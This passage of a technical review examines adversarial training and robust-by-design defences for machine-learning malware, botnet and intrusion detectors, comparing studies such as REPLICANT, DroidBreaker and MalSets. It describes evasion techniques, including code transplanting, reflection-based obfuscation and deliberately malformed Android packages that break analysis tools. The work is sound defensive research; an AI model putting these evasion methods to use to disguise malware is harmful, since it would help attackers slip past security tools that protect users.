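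The researchers used two datasets. DREBIN20 contains about 150,000 apps from 2016 to 2018, and APIGraph contains about 323,000 from 2012 to 2018. Roughly a tenth of the apps in each are malicious. The researchers described the apps with two feature sets. The first is the 10,000 most informative DREBIN features, which are sparse because most are zero for any given app. The second is RAMDA, a much denser set of 379 features. They trained a linear support vector machine, a shallow decision tree and a deep neural network on each feature set.

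The researchers generated training examples with four attacks. PGD and JSMA change feature vectors without ensuring that a working app could have them, while PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid produce realizable examples. PK-Greedy (PK stands for perfect knowledge) is the white-box attack by Pierazzi and colleagues that inserts code from harmless apps. EvadeDroid is a black-box attack that uses only the detector's verdicts. The researchers tested the hardened detectors against only PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, using 1,000 malicious apps that had been caught in their original form.

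In the main comparisons, the attacker could change no more features than the training attack could. Matching the limits makes the settings fair to compare, but it favours the defender, who in practice would have to guess the attacker's limit. The researchers also built the datasets to keep concept drift low, so the results apply to an up-to-date detector.

### Relative robustness

Some detectors resist an attack quite well before anyone hardens them. A high robust accuracy after adversarial training may therefore owe little to the training. Bostani and colleagues correct for this with a measure that they call relative robustness:

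R_rel = (R_h − R_v) / (100 − R_v) × 100

R_v and R_h are the robust accuracies, in per cent, of the original ("vanilla") detector and the hardened one. The numerator is the improvement, and the denominator is the largest possible improvement. If a detector catches 40% of attacked malware before adversarial training and 70% afterwards, it has gained 30 points out of a possible 60, so its relative robustness is 50%. A detector that goes from 80% to 90% also scores 50%, although it has gained only 10 points.

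The measure is equivalent to the proportional fall in the attack success rate. In the first example, adversarial training cut that rate from 60% to 30%, which gives a score of 50%. The best scores for MalConv were about 94% for Disp, 77% for IPR and 64% for Kreuk. A negative score means that training made the detector easier to evade.

Relative robustness is useful for judging adversarial training, but defenders choosing which detector to deploy also need the absolute figures. A detector that improves from 0% to 50% has a relative robustness of 50%, and one that improves from 80% to 85% has a relative robustness of only 25%, yet the second lets through far less malware.

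### Model type, feature density and the share of disguised malware

The type of model had the clearest effect. The following table gives F1 scores on unaltered apps from DREBIN20, before and after adversarial training on three of the attacks. The number of features that the attacks could change ranged from 25 to 100, depending on the detector.

| Features | Detector | Before | After PGD | After JSMA | After PK-Greedy |
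|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Neural network | 88.9% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% |
| DREBIN | Linear | 86.1% | 72.6% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| DREBIN | Decision tree | 81.4% | 79.4% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| RAMDA | Neural network | 82.8% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| RAMDA | Linear | 71.3% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 70.9% |
| RAMDA | Decision tree | 79.5% | 63.8% | 72.3% | 77.5% |

The neural network lost at most 1.5 points. The linear detector lost 13.5 points after PGD training with DREBIN features and 19.5 with RAMDA, probably because it has to give each feature the same weight in every app, as in the earlier worked example.

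The linear detector often became very robust in exchange. With RAMDA features and PGD training at limits of 50 to 60 changes, it scored between 75 and 78% against PK-Greedy, while the neural network scored between 56 and 59%. These figures alone favour the linear detector, but its F1 score was only 51.0% at a similar limit of 65 changes. Robustness figures mean very little without a measure of clean performance. In the extreme case, a detector that flags every app has a robust accuracy of 100%, because it catches all disguised malware, but its F1 score is about 18% where a tenth of apps are malicious.

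Feature density also affected robustness. Bostani and colleagues hardened 20 neural networks on each feature set with JSMA, using DREBIN20 and limits from 5 to 100 feature changes. Relative robustness against PK-Greedy exceeded 50% in 12 of the 20 networks with DREBIN features and 17 of the 20 with RAMDA features. They attribute this to a training attack being able to uncover more of a detector's weak spots when there are fewer places where they can occur. Fifty changes affect 13% of RAMDA's features but only 0.5% of DREBIN's.

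They therefore recommend dense, compact feature sets. But the table shows that all three detectors had lower F1 scores with RAMDA even before hardening. The neural network scored 6 points lower and the linear detector almost 15. A compact feature set may make adversarial training more effective but still leave the defender with a worse detector for everyday use.

Bostani and colleagues also varied the share of training malware that was disguised, from 10% to 100%, with the limit fixed at 50 changes. For neural networks, a larger share often improved robustness while barely reducing clean performance. For the linear detector with DREBIN features, it raised relative robustness above 60%, but the F1 score fell markedly. The researchers advise starting with a small share and increasing it while monitoring both measures. This seems sensible, but it adds computing time, and training a single detector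 took them between 4 and 140 hours.

Letting the training attack make more changes was a less reliable way to gain robustness. Neural networks showed no consistent trend in robustness between 5 and 100 changes. In a separate test with DREBIN features, the researchers raised the limit for PGD training to as many as 800 changes while keeping the attacker's limit fixed, and very large limits helped little or did harm. Lucas and colleagues had similar results with larger Kreuk attacks, but the damage was much more severe.

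Results also depended on the dataset. Detectors trained on APIGraph often did better than those trained on DREBIN20, both on ordinary apps and under attack. Plots show malicious and harmless apps more clearly separated in APIGraph. If the two classes hardly overlap, a detector can flag disguised malware without flagging many harmless apps that resemble it. But defenders can't choose how similar real malware is to harmless software, so good results on a cleanly separated dataset may not carry over to real use.

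### When realizable training examples help

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that malware detectors hardened with realizable adversarial examples, meaning altered malware that still works, were more robust to realistic attacks than those hardened with unrealizable ones. Bostani and colleagues confirm that realizable examples preserve performance on unmodified samples, which matters most for linear detectors and, with RAMDA features, for decision trees.

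Robustness depended on both the training examples and the attack. A neural network using DREBIN features and trained on PK-Greedy examples reached 63.6% robustness against PK-Greedy, but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. The same network trained on JSMA examples, which need not correspond to any working app, reached 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. The two kinds of training gave almost the same F1 scores on clean data, so clean performance does not explain the difference.

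Bostani and colleagues call these figures robust accuracy in one place and robust accuracy gained from adversarial training in another, so they may be improvements over the original network rather than totals. If so, the 0.3% would mean that training on PK-Greedy hardly changed the network's resistance to EvadeDroid, not that nearly every EvadeDroid attack succeeded. On either reading, training on realistic examples, which take a lot of computation to generate, protected the network against only one of two realistic attacks.

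This is probably because PK-Greedy changes a fairly narrow set of features, and EvadeDroid can find others among the 10,000 available that the training did not cover. Training on realizable examples from either attack helped linear detectors and decision trees with DREBIN features even less.

Training on realizable examples worked much better with the compact RAMDA features. Training on EvadeDroid gave both the neural network and the decision tree strong protection against EvadeDroid and PK-Greedy. A linear detector trained on EvadeDroid reached 31.7% against PK-Greedy with RAMDA features and 0.5% with DREBIN features. To see why, the researchers counted how often each feature changed during training and during the later attacks. For the neural network, EvadeDroid training had often changed features that both attacks later targeted. The researchers suggest that in a small feature space, EvadeDroid's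 less directed search may cover more weak spots than PK-Greedy, which concentrates on those the gradients point to.

The researchers also measured how smooth the detectors' decision boundaries were, since earlier work had linked smoothness to robustness. They found no dependable connection.

On this basis, Bostani and colleagues recommend realizable examples for neural networks with dense features. With sparse features, they consider unrealizable examples acceptable for neural networks and decision trees. They advise against adversarial training for linear detectors unless the training attack is mild. These recommendations come from tests on two feature sets and three kinds of model, all for Android, and the tests with realizable training examples used only DREBIN20. The recommendations seem reasonable as starting points, but a defender with a different detector would have to test them again.

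The experiments on raw bytes also suggest that training examples need not be working programs. Before GreedyBlock, Lucas and colleagues tried a cruder method called Greedy, which overwrites the most influential 1% of a program's bytes and usually breaks the program. Training on the results reduced Disp's success from 90% to 67% and Kreuk's from 84% to 54%, but clean detection fell from 96% to 86%. GreedyBlock imitates the real attacks more closely and stays nearer to ordinary programs. The team reports that it avoids most of this loss, even though the programs it produces do not run. It therefore seems to matter less whether a training example works than whether it changes what an attacker would change. Using real attacks is one way to ensure this, but it can fail, as the PK-Greedy result shows.

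### Four mistakes in measuring robustness

Bostani and colleagues end by identifying four common assumptions that can make a hardened detector look safer than it is or make comparisons between detectors unreliable. One is that robust accuracy alone is enough to compare training methods. If two detectors differed in robustness before training, their robust accuracy afterwards reflects that difference as well as the effect of the training. Relative robustness addresses this problem.

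Repeating an experiment and averaging the results reduces the influence of chance, but Bostani and colleagues consider it impractical for studies with hundreds of detectors. They recommend instead fixing the random seeds, the starting values for every random choice in training, so that anyone with the same hardware and software gets the same result.

Fixing the random seed makes a result reproducible, but it doesn't show that the result is typical. One of the decision trees scored 58.1% against PK-Greedy when the training attack could make 50 changes, 18.8% at 55 changes and 49.2% at 60. The limit of 55 may itself have caused the drop, but an unlucky run seems at least as plausible, and a fixed seed would reproduce it every time. Repeating important comparisons with a few different seeds still seems worthwhile.

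A realistic attack must also survive preprocessing, though researchers tend to assume it is enough that the malware still works. Grosse and colleagues' attack does not survive it. Bostani and colleagues question whether bytes added to parts of a file that never run, as in the Kreuk attack, would survive either. Lucas and colleagues accept that a defender can blank out such bytes before classification, but say an attacker could obscure which bytes are executable. If blanking them out works, the 30% of Kreuk attacks that still succeeded after hardening are less worrying, and the reduction from 84% is less valuable.

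A white-box attack is not always the worst case, because a detector can withstand a demanding one and still fail against an attacker who knows less but has better tools. In most of Bostani and colleagues' tests with varying shares of disguised malware, neural networks hardened with PGD on DREBIN20 resisted PK-Greedy better than they resisted EvadeDroid, even though PK-Greedy uses full knowledge of the detector and EvadeDroid uses only its verdicts. This does not show that knowledge is useless to an attacker, because the two attacks can make different code changes. An attacker with full knowledge and EvadeDroid's changes could do at least as well as EvadeDroid.

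## Does the protection hold against attacks the defender did not train on?

Defenders have to harden a detector before they know which attacks it will face. Training made the Android network more resistant to PK-Greedy but added almost no protection against EvadeDroid, which suggests that this is a serious problem. A new attack can differ from the training attack in how it searches through the same modifications, in which modifications it can make, or in its threat model, meaning what the attacker knows and which part of the system they can alter.

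### A new search strategy

Comparisons of attacks often fail to separate the modifications available to an attacker from the strategy for choosing among them. *REPLICANT* gives every attacker the same pieces of code from harmless apps, so differences in success reflect strategy alone.

The paper's own attack, also called REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In the black-box version, the program at each step either adds another piece of code or submits the app to the detector, which returns only a verdict. An evasion earns a large reward, while every modification and every failed submission brings a small penalty. The program learns a general policy that works on malware it was not trained on. The white-box version, which the researchers used for hardening, instead rewards each modification in proportion to how far it lowers the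 detector's score.

The researchers compared it with APG, the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues called PK-Greedy above. APG ranks pieces of code by how much each would lower the score and adds the ones that would lower it most. It makes no random choices, so it tends to reuse the same few pieces.

They hardened seven detectors that use DREBIN features by training them for 15 rounds on one attack or the other, then ran the white-box versions of both attacks against each detector. The test malware came from the two years after the training data and included only apps that all the detectors had caught in their unaltered form. Without hardening, REPLICANT evaded these detectors almost every time. The table shows attack success rates after hardening, averaged over ten repetitions and two training periods.

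| Detector | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by APG | Trained on APG, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on APG, attacked by APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SecSVM (linear, evenly spread weights) | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
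| RAMDA (neural network) | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
| HCC (neural network) | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

The most worrying results are for the random forest, RAMDA and DRMD after training on APG. APG succeeded against them less than 20% of the time, but REPLICANT evaded them 77 to 87% of the time using the same modifications. A defender who tested only with APG would have thought them fairly safe.

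Training on REPLICANT carried over much better on average, but there were exceptions. APG still succeeded in about half of its attempts against HCC, whichever attack the researchers used for training. DeepDrebin did about equally well against APG after either kind of training. Training the linear detector on APG did not protect it even against APG.

The researchers attribute the difference to the variety of the training examples. REPLICANT's crude early evasions go into the training set along with its later ones, so the detector trains on many disguised versions of the same malware. This explanation is plausible, but the method may also produce more examples than APG does, which could account for part of the benefit.

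Training on REPLICANT also reduced performance on clean data slightly more than training on APG did. In the first month of testing, the average F1 score fell from 80.4% to 74.8% with REPLICANT, compared with 77.3% with APG. Most of the loss came from a few detectors. SecSVM's score fell from 78.7% to 60.8% and DRMD's from 76.8% to 65.9%, while the scores of the other three neural networks changed by little more than a point.

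### New modifications

The same researchers then tested attackers who acquire modifications that the defender did not have. They repeated the hardening with only half of the pieces of code. When the attacker was limited to that half too, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time against detectors trained on REPLICANT and 49.5% against those trained on APG. The researchers then returned the missing pieces to the attacker, a tenth of the full set at a time. With the full set, REPLICANT succeeded 91.3% and 96.1% of the time, respectively. Training on REPLICANT gave better protection at every stage, but its advantage shrank from about 41 percentage points to 5.

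For both the 91.3% and the 9.9% in the table, the attacker had the full set of modifications and the defender trained on REPLICANT. The main difference is that the detectors behind the 9.9% were trained on the full set. So the added pieces of code worked because the other detectors had not been trained against them, not because the code was unusually powerful.

An example with invented numbers shows why training on half of the modifications can give far less than half of the protection. Suppose a linear detector scores a malicious app 1.5 points above its threshold, and 20 harmless-looking components each lower the score by 0.4, so the attacker can evade detection by adding any four. The defender trains on ten of the components, which reduces their weights to zero. Those ten no longer help the attacker, but adding any four of the other ten still works every time. To stop the attack, the defender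 would have to neutralise 17 of the 20, because the remaining three would lower the score by only 1.2.

Adversarial training teaches a detector to handle only the changes that the training attack finds. The detector may still generalise to related changes, as MalConv did from Disp to Kreuk, but only if those changes affect it in similar ways. A weak search strategy causes the same problem as a missing modification. If APG never uses a piece of code during training, the detector learns no more about it than if the piece had been unavailable.

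The available modifications may also matter more to an attacker than a clever strategy does. In black-box tests on unhardened detectors, an attacker who chose pieces of code at random and submitted the app at random moments evaded detection within 20 queries 59.4% of the time, compared with 65.2% for APG and 78.8% for REPLICANT. These figures are averages over 1,764 combinations of target and practice detector, many of them poorly matched. When the practice detector was the same type as the target, REPLICANT reached 96.6% and random choice 62.6%, so strategy helps more when the attacker has a good practice detector.

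All of these pieces of code add features to an app. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) show in *DroidBreaker* that attackers can also hide features an app already has. Their tool encrypts web addresses, renames components and makes API calls through reflection. With reflection, an app looks up a function by name while running, so the call doesn't appear in the code. The torch app from the start of this account scored 0.7, and a suspicious web address contributed 0.9 to that score. Encrypting the address would lower the score to −0.2, and the attacker would not have to add any components to offset it.

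In white-box tests on 100 malicious apps, DroidBreaker always evaded both DREBIN and SecSVM, changing an average of one feature for DREBIN and 6.2 for SecSVM. The researchers also uploaded altered apps to VirusTotal, where the share of antivirus engines that flagged them fell from 27% to 13%. Signing the apps again without changing their code lowered the share only to 22%.

*DroidBreaker* also casts doubt on the kind of modification behind the *REPLICANT* results. Scano and colleagues ran Pierazzi and colleagues' original code-transplanting software on 100 apps. It built four that evaded DREBIN, all of which crashed when started, and none that evaded SecSVM. After two repairs to the software, the attack always succeeded and the apps ran, but only 32 of 50 reproduced the original's API calls (the paper's text gives 38), compared with 46 of 50 for DroidBreaker's own apps. *REPLICANT* used pieces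 of code from the same line of work and calculated their effects on the feature vector without building every app, so some of its successful evasions might not work as malware. This makes the 91.3% figure a less reliable estimate of real danger, but it affects the comparison with 9.9% much less because both figures have the same weakness.

### A different threat model

The third gap is between attackers who work on different representations of a program. Li and colleagues studied it with AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that turns each program into an image and passes it to a neural network designed for images. AdvDA handles concept drift by learning features that make older and newer programs look alike. Each month for five months in 2024, the researchers updated it with 500 newly labelled programs and tested it on the following month's malware.

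A white-box attacker used PGD to alter the image directly, changing each pixel by at most 2 of its 255 brightness levels in the weaker version of the attack and at most 8 in the stronger version. A black-box attacker, who saw only the detector's score, used MalGuise to rewrite the program itself. MalGuise redirects function calls through an added section of code containing instructions with no effect, and searches for the combination of calls and instructions that lowers the score most.

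Adversarial training gave only narrow protection, even within one type of attack. Without it, PGD succeeded every time. Training on weak PGD examples from both older and recent programs cut the weaker attack's success to 3.2%, but the stronger attack still evaded the same model 75.9% of the time. Training on stronger PGD examples reduced that to 12.1%, but the model then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware, compared with 70.3% for the undefended detector. (These figures average over false-positive rates of 0.5, 1 and 2%.)

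MalGuise succeeded only 12.9% of the time against the undefended detector. Training on MalGuise versions of the recent malware cut this to 5.1% and left clean performance almost unchanged, at 70.0%.

Neither defence helped against the other attack. PGD evaded every model trained on MalGuise examples in every case, at both strengths. MalGuise succeeded 10 to 15% of the time against models trained on PGD, about the same as with no defence. Li and colleagues attribute this to how the two attacks change the image. PGD changes every pixel slightly, while MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places, so a network that learns to ignore faint noise across the whole image does not learn to ignore an altered patch.

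The MalGuise defence that also rewrites the older malware took 77 times as long as an ordinary update. It lowered MalGuise's success from 5.1% to 3.2%, but it also cut the detection of unaltered malware by more than half, to 31.3%. The researchers think the detector learned from unrepresentative examples, because the rewritten older programs resembled neither ordinary malware nor the malware of the following months.

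These figures have several limitations. PGD changed images without checking that a working program could produce them, so the fall from 100% to 3.2% is mainly evidence about feature-space robustness. The MalGuise results are more realistic, but there was less evasion to prevent, and the evasion rate without the defence varied considerably from month to month. AdvDA's low starting rate seems to come from its design, since MalGuise evaded the raw-byte detector MalConv more than 90% of the time in the researchers' own check. The tests used only malware that all nine models caught, so they left out the borderline programs that are probably easiest to disguise.

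Li and colleagues suggest running two models, each hardened against a different attack, and raising an alert if either flags the program. An attacker would then have to evade both. Li and colleagues haven't tested this, and the combined system would raise the false alarms of both models.

### Attacks before there are any features

Everything so far assumes that the detector can read the file. The survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020) distinguishes a classifier that gives similar vectors the same label from a feature extractor that gives similar vectors to programs with the same function. It identifies the extractor as the main challenge. Adversarial training changes only the classifier, so it cannot help when the extractor fails to turn a file into a meaningful vector.

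Criminals already produce such files. An Android package is a ZIP archive, in which each file has its own header and an index at the end repeats much of the same information. *Unpacking the Unpackable* (2026), a report by the fraud-prevention company Cleafy, describes malware whose developers deliberately break this structure. Android's installer tolerates the errors, but many analysis tools do not. For example, a developer can label a file with a compression method that does not exist. Android treats the file as uncompressed and installs the app normally, but an analysis tool may look for the missing method and fail. Other packages contain a folder with the same name as an essential file, or mark a file as needing a password in either its header or the index, but not both.

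Attackers often target the manifest, where DREBIN gets many of its features, such as permissions. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes reading the manifest as the first step in the static analysis of an Android app. Cleafy found that changing a single byte at the start of the manifest can stop strict tools from reading it. Malware authors also declare more strings than the manifest contains, which makes tools look for data past the end of the file.

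Cleafy counts more than 3,000 malicious samples with malformed packages and reports that the technique initially prevented it from classifying one sample as TrickMo, a known malware family. The count may exaggerate the threat. Paganini's *Over 3,000 Android Malware spotted using unsupported/unknown compression methods to avoid detection* describes an earlier case with a similar total, in which most of the samples were too badly damaged for Android itself to load and only 71 worked. It is unclear whether Cleafy's samples have the same problem.

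Cleafy examined the effect on analysts' tools, not on machine-learning detectors, whose response will depend on how their designers handle errors. If a DREBIN-style detector skipped whatever it could not read, it might represent the torch app as a vector of zeros. The app's score would then be the constant, −1.0, and the detector would pass it as harmless. Training on disguised torch apps would not help, because the detector would have no features to weigh.

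The remedies are in the software that reads the file. Cleafy has released a free tool, Malfixer, that repairs malformed packages so that ordinary tools can open them. Its developers based it on just over 70 samples, so new kinds of damage may get past it. A defender could also make the extractor as tolerant as Android, or treat an unreadable package as suspicious. The last option seems sensible for apps that install successfully, since it is evidence of tampering when Android can install a package that the extractor can't read. A defender would first want to know, though, how often honest developers produce such files by accident.

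### Detectors that are robust by construction

Instead of training against examples, a defender can restrict the form of the model so that certain attacks cannot work. The main approach for malware is monotonicity. A monotone detector's score can never fall when a feature is added or increased:

if x ≤ x′ in every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

For a linear detector, this means that no weight can be negative. In the torch app example, the weights of the advertising component (−0.4) and of each added component (−0.5) would have to rise to at least zero. If they were zero and the other weights stayed the same, the app would score 1.1, and nothing the attacker added could lower that score.

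The drawback is that the detector can no longer count anything in an app's favour, so a legitimate messaging app with permission to send texts will pass only if the suspicious evidence in it stays below the threshold.

The guarantee in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) holds if the model is monotone and the attacker's modifications never decrease any feature. No permitted modification can then lower a program's score, so a program that already scores above the threshold stays above it. The proof places no limit on the number or size of the modifications, which suits malware because nobody checks whether a file has grown.

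They also prove a converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one that uses suitably transformed features. In principle, then, monotonicity need not reduce accuracy. But the theorem gives no method for finding those features, and in practice the loss of accuracy can be large. Gimenez and colleagues tested Windows detectors on 40 features, such as the number of sections in the file, that they had hand-picked because attackers without the source code would struggle to reduce them. They compared these with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. The table gives the AUC on unaltered programs and the share of attacked malware that the detector still caught. The AUC is the chance that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one (50% for guesswork).

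| Features | Detector | AUC | Attacked malware still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 picked by hand | Neural network | 89.9% | 100% |
| 40 picked by hand | Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% |
| 40 picked by hand | Decision trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 picked by hand | Monotone decision trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER | Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
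| EMBER | ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |

With the hand-picked features, monotonicity lowered AUC by 16 to 21 points and prevented almost no additional evasion in these tests, because the ordinary neural network also detected every attack. The tests were fairly mild, with eight black-box attacks on 200 programs and one minute for each attack. The ordinary network's 100% detection rate shows only that these eight attacks failed, whereas the monotone models' rate follows from a proof.

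The EMBER rows show that a monotone model alone is not enough. Some EMBER features are proportions, such as how often each byte occurs in readable text. An attacker who adds text full of one byte lowers the proportions of all the others, and the proof does not apply when features can decrease. The monotone network was easier to evade than the ordinary one.

ERDALT, the researchers' own method, tries to learn suitable features from examples of attacks. For example, if attackers replace the API call CreateFile with its equivalent, CreateFileEx, the count of the original call falls but the sum of the two counts stays the same. ERDALT looks for combinations like this that known modifications cannot reduce, and feeds them to a monotone network. Its AUC of 93.0% is much better than that of the monotone models with hand-picked features, but its guarantee covers only the modifications represented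 in its training examples. Ordinary adversarial training on the same number of examples did about as well, stopping roughly 95% of attacks with no loss of AUC for the tree-based models.

On Android, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, try to reduce the cost of monotonicity with a detector called MalSets. Linear detectors and ordinary neural networks begin by adding up the contributions of an app's features, which is how harmless features come to cancel out malicious ones. MalSets converts each feature into a list of numbers and then keeps only the largest value in each position:

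score = g( max over features s of φ(s) )

Here φ turns a feature into numbers and g is a monotone network. If the permission to send texts produces a 0.9 in some position, no added feature can bring that position below 0.9. Only g has to be monotone, so φ can be as flexible as the designer likes. Because φ takes features as text, it can also handle ones that were not in the training data. This is a considerable advantage over a fixed list of features, because 85% of the distinct features in the test period of the researchers' dataset had never appeared in the training year.

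None of five families of attack, including white-box ones, evaded MalSets. Herzog and colleagues report that it had the highest F1 score under attack of all the detectors they tested, and that no other detector beat it on both attacked and unaltered apps. Some detectors could still do better on unaltered apps alone, which may matter more to a defender who rarely faces disguised malware. An earlier monotone detector by Incer and colleagues lost about 13% of its detection rate, a loss its designers considered necessary for security.

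Other guarantees are less strict. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) proposes limiting how much an attacker can gain from features that are easy to change. Such features may still decide borderline cases, but changing them alone cannot reverse a high-confidence detection. Another method, randomised smoothing, typically classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a vote, which yields a proof that no sufficiently small change can reverse the result. Gimenez and colleagues note that it significantly lowered accuracy when used on Windows malware, and a guarantee that covers only small changes offers little protection when attackers can add as much code as they like.

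The guarantee for monotone detectors is also limited to attacks that add features. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) objected that attackers can often delete content easily, and Herzog and colleagues explicitly leave removal and obfuscation out of scope. DroidBreaker relies on these changes. They may work especially well against a monotone detector, because if adding a feature can never lower the score, hiding one can never raise it. If the extractor could not read any of an app's features, the app would receive the lowest score the detector can give.

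## Does adversarial training work for network, web and phishing detectors?

The operator of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, can disguise its traffic by delaying packets, padding them or sending extra ones. But the traffic must still follow the network protocol, or the receiving machine will reject it. For example, a computer can't acknowledge a packet before the other side has sent it. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) points out that changing one of the numbers that describe a connection may also set off an alarm, because those numbers are linked. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adds that some features determine which values many others can take. For instance, a record's service has to be compatible with its transport protocol.

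In an SQL injection attack, the attacker types part of a database command into a web form, such as a login box, hoping that the site's database will execute it. The attacker can reword the command as long as the database still does the same thing. A phisher can likewise rewrite a page's HTML, the code behind the page, as long as the page still looks right to the victim. *PhishLang* (2024) describes attacks that change a page's source but keep its layout.

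### Do training examples have to be realistic?

Examples that ignore these limits are much faster to generate. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on such examples protects models against realistic attacks in three domains. In each domain, they trained one model on examples from a fast, unrealistic attack and another on examples from a slower, realistic one, then tested both against realistic attacks.

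- For text, they used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, tweets and news stories. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, misspells important words. The realistic one, TextFooler, replaces them with synonyms.
- For botnets, they trained neural networks on traffic from three botnets in CTU-13, a standard dataset. The unrealistic attack was PGD. The realistic one, FENCE, changes related features together so that they remain consistent.
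- For Windows malware, they used a random forest. The unrealistic attack was again PGD, and the realistic one was AIMED, which alters programs and runs them in a sandbox to check that they still work.

The table shows robust accuracy against TextFooler, FENCE or AIMED. For the text tasks, this is the share of altered texts that the model still classified correctly. The last column gives clean performance for the same three models in the same order, as accuracy for text and malware and AUC for botnets.

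| Task | Not hardened | Hardened on unrealistic examples | Hardened on realistic examples | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% | 83.7 / 83.4 / 80.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% | 81.0 / 77.1 / 78.5% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% | 89.6 / 89.8 / 89.9% |
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% | 97.5 / 97.3 / 96.6% |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9% | 100% | 100% | 63.5 / 63.5 / 59.6% |
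| Virut botnet | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 80.0 / 78.8 / 71.9% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% | 90.6 / 90.6 / 91.2% |

Training on unrealistic adversarial examples worked as well as training on realistic ones for botnet detection, helped somewhat for text and barely helped for malware. Robust accuracy against the AIMED malware attack stayed flat when the number of unrealistic training examples rose from 1,500 to 6,000.

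Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing how the attacks move an input through feature space. In the botnet tests, PGD and FENCE moved inputs in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). In the traffic the researchers examined in detail, both attacks made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443, which encrypted web traffic uses. A detector that learned to rely less on that feature was protected against both attacks.

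For malware, the similarity between PGD and AIMED was only 0.39, and AIMED moved programs much further. The researchers also tried MoEvA2, an attack whose examples all obeyed known rules about the features, but robust accuracy after training on them was 75.8%, slightly lower than before. MoEvA2 had mostly changed how often each byte occurs, whereas AIMED also changed features that describe imported API calls. Obeying the rules is therefore not enough if the training attack changes different features from the real one, as Bostani and colleagues also concluded for Android.

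The results for text fell in between. DeepWordBug and TextFooler pushed sentences in similar directions, but DeepWordBug's misspelled sentences clustered in a few places, while TextFooler's sentences were more spread out. Training on misspellings therefore didn't fix many of the model's weak spots.

The domain itself may not have caused these differences, though. PGD and FENCE both follow the gradients of the same neural network, so it is unsurprising that they exposed the same weakness. A random forest has no gradients, so the researchers had to compute the malware PGD examples against a separate neural network. They also generated new botnet examples throughout training but retrained the malware detector only once, on stored examples. Training on a better-matched attack might have helped the malware detector more.

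The perfect botnet scores are also less impressive than they look. The Rbot detector had an AUC of 63.5% before hardening, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and a detector that can barely recognise the botnet is of little use however robust it is. Training on FENCE examples lowered the Virut detector's AUC by 8 points, although the paper describes clean performance as unaffected. AUC also does not show how many false alarms accompanied the 100%. FENCE alters features rather than packets, because the researchers knew of no attack on botnet detectors that works on the traffic itself.

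### Network traffic that could not exist

Many studies of intrusion detectors use attacks that ignore protocol rules and the links between features, according to *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025). One common choice is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes a record in a single large gradient step and does not by itself keep the record consistent. Training on single-step attacks like this did not prepare Mądry and colleagues' networks for PGD, which takes many smaller steps.

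Testing attacks only on traffic held in memory as numbers can exaggerate the threat. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) applied FGSM to traffic in this form. When the researchers saved the altered traffic as ordinary packet recordings and read it back in, the changes hid the attacks less well or not at all. An experiment without this step would count such attacks as successes even though they might fail on a real network.

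The same shortcut can exaggerate the value of a defence. A detector trained on many records like the earlier connection summary, with 10 packets, 5,500 bytes and an average packet size of 450 bytes, could learn to label traffic as malicious when its numbers don't add up. It would then do very well in a test with more records of this kind, but it would have learned nothing useful about real attackers, because the numbers in real traffic always add up.

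*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) combines several classifiers with adversarial training and tests them on two old benchmarks, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. On NSL-KDD, the system detected 100% of attacks disguised with FGSM. When the attacks came from a generative adversarial network, a neural network trained to produce convincing fakes, it detected 87.6% on NSL-KDD and 91.2% on UNSW-NB15. But in one of the paper's comparisons, a simple classifier that compares each record with its nearest neighbours in the training data had the best F1 score under every condition. That classifier was trained only on unaltered traffic, so it is doubtful how much the adversarial training contributed.

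The age of the data is another problem. NSL-KDD comes from traffic simulated in 1998 and contains few of the applications or attacks found on networks today. Researchers would learn little about current traffic by applying even a realistic disguise to data like this.

*Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a hardened detector for internet-connected devices was 95.3% accurate on ordinary traffic and 94.5% accurate under FGSM. However, accuracy varied widely by type of traffic. On unaltered records, the detector correctly identified only 30% of man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone secretly relays messages between two parties. It also mistook about 2% of the 1.08 million harmless test records for attacks, producing over 20,000 false alarms.

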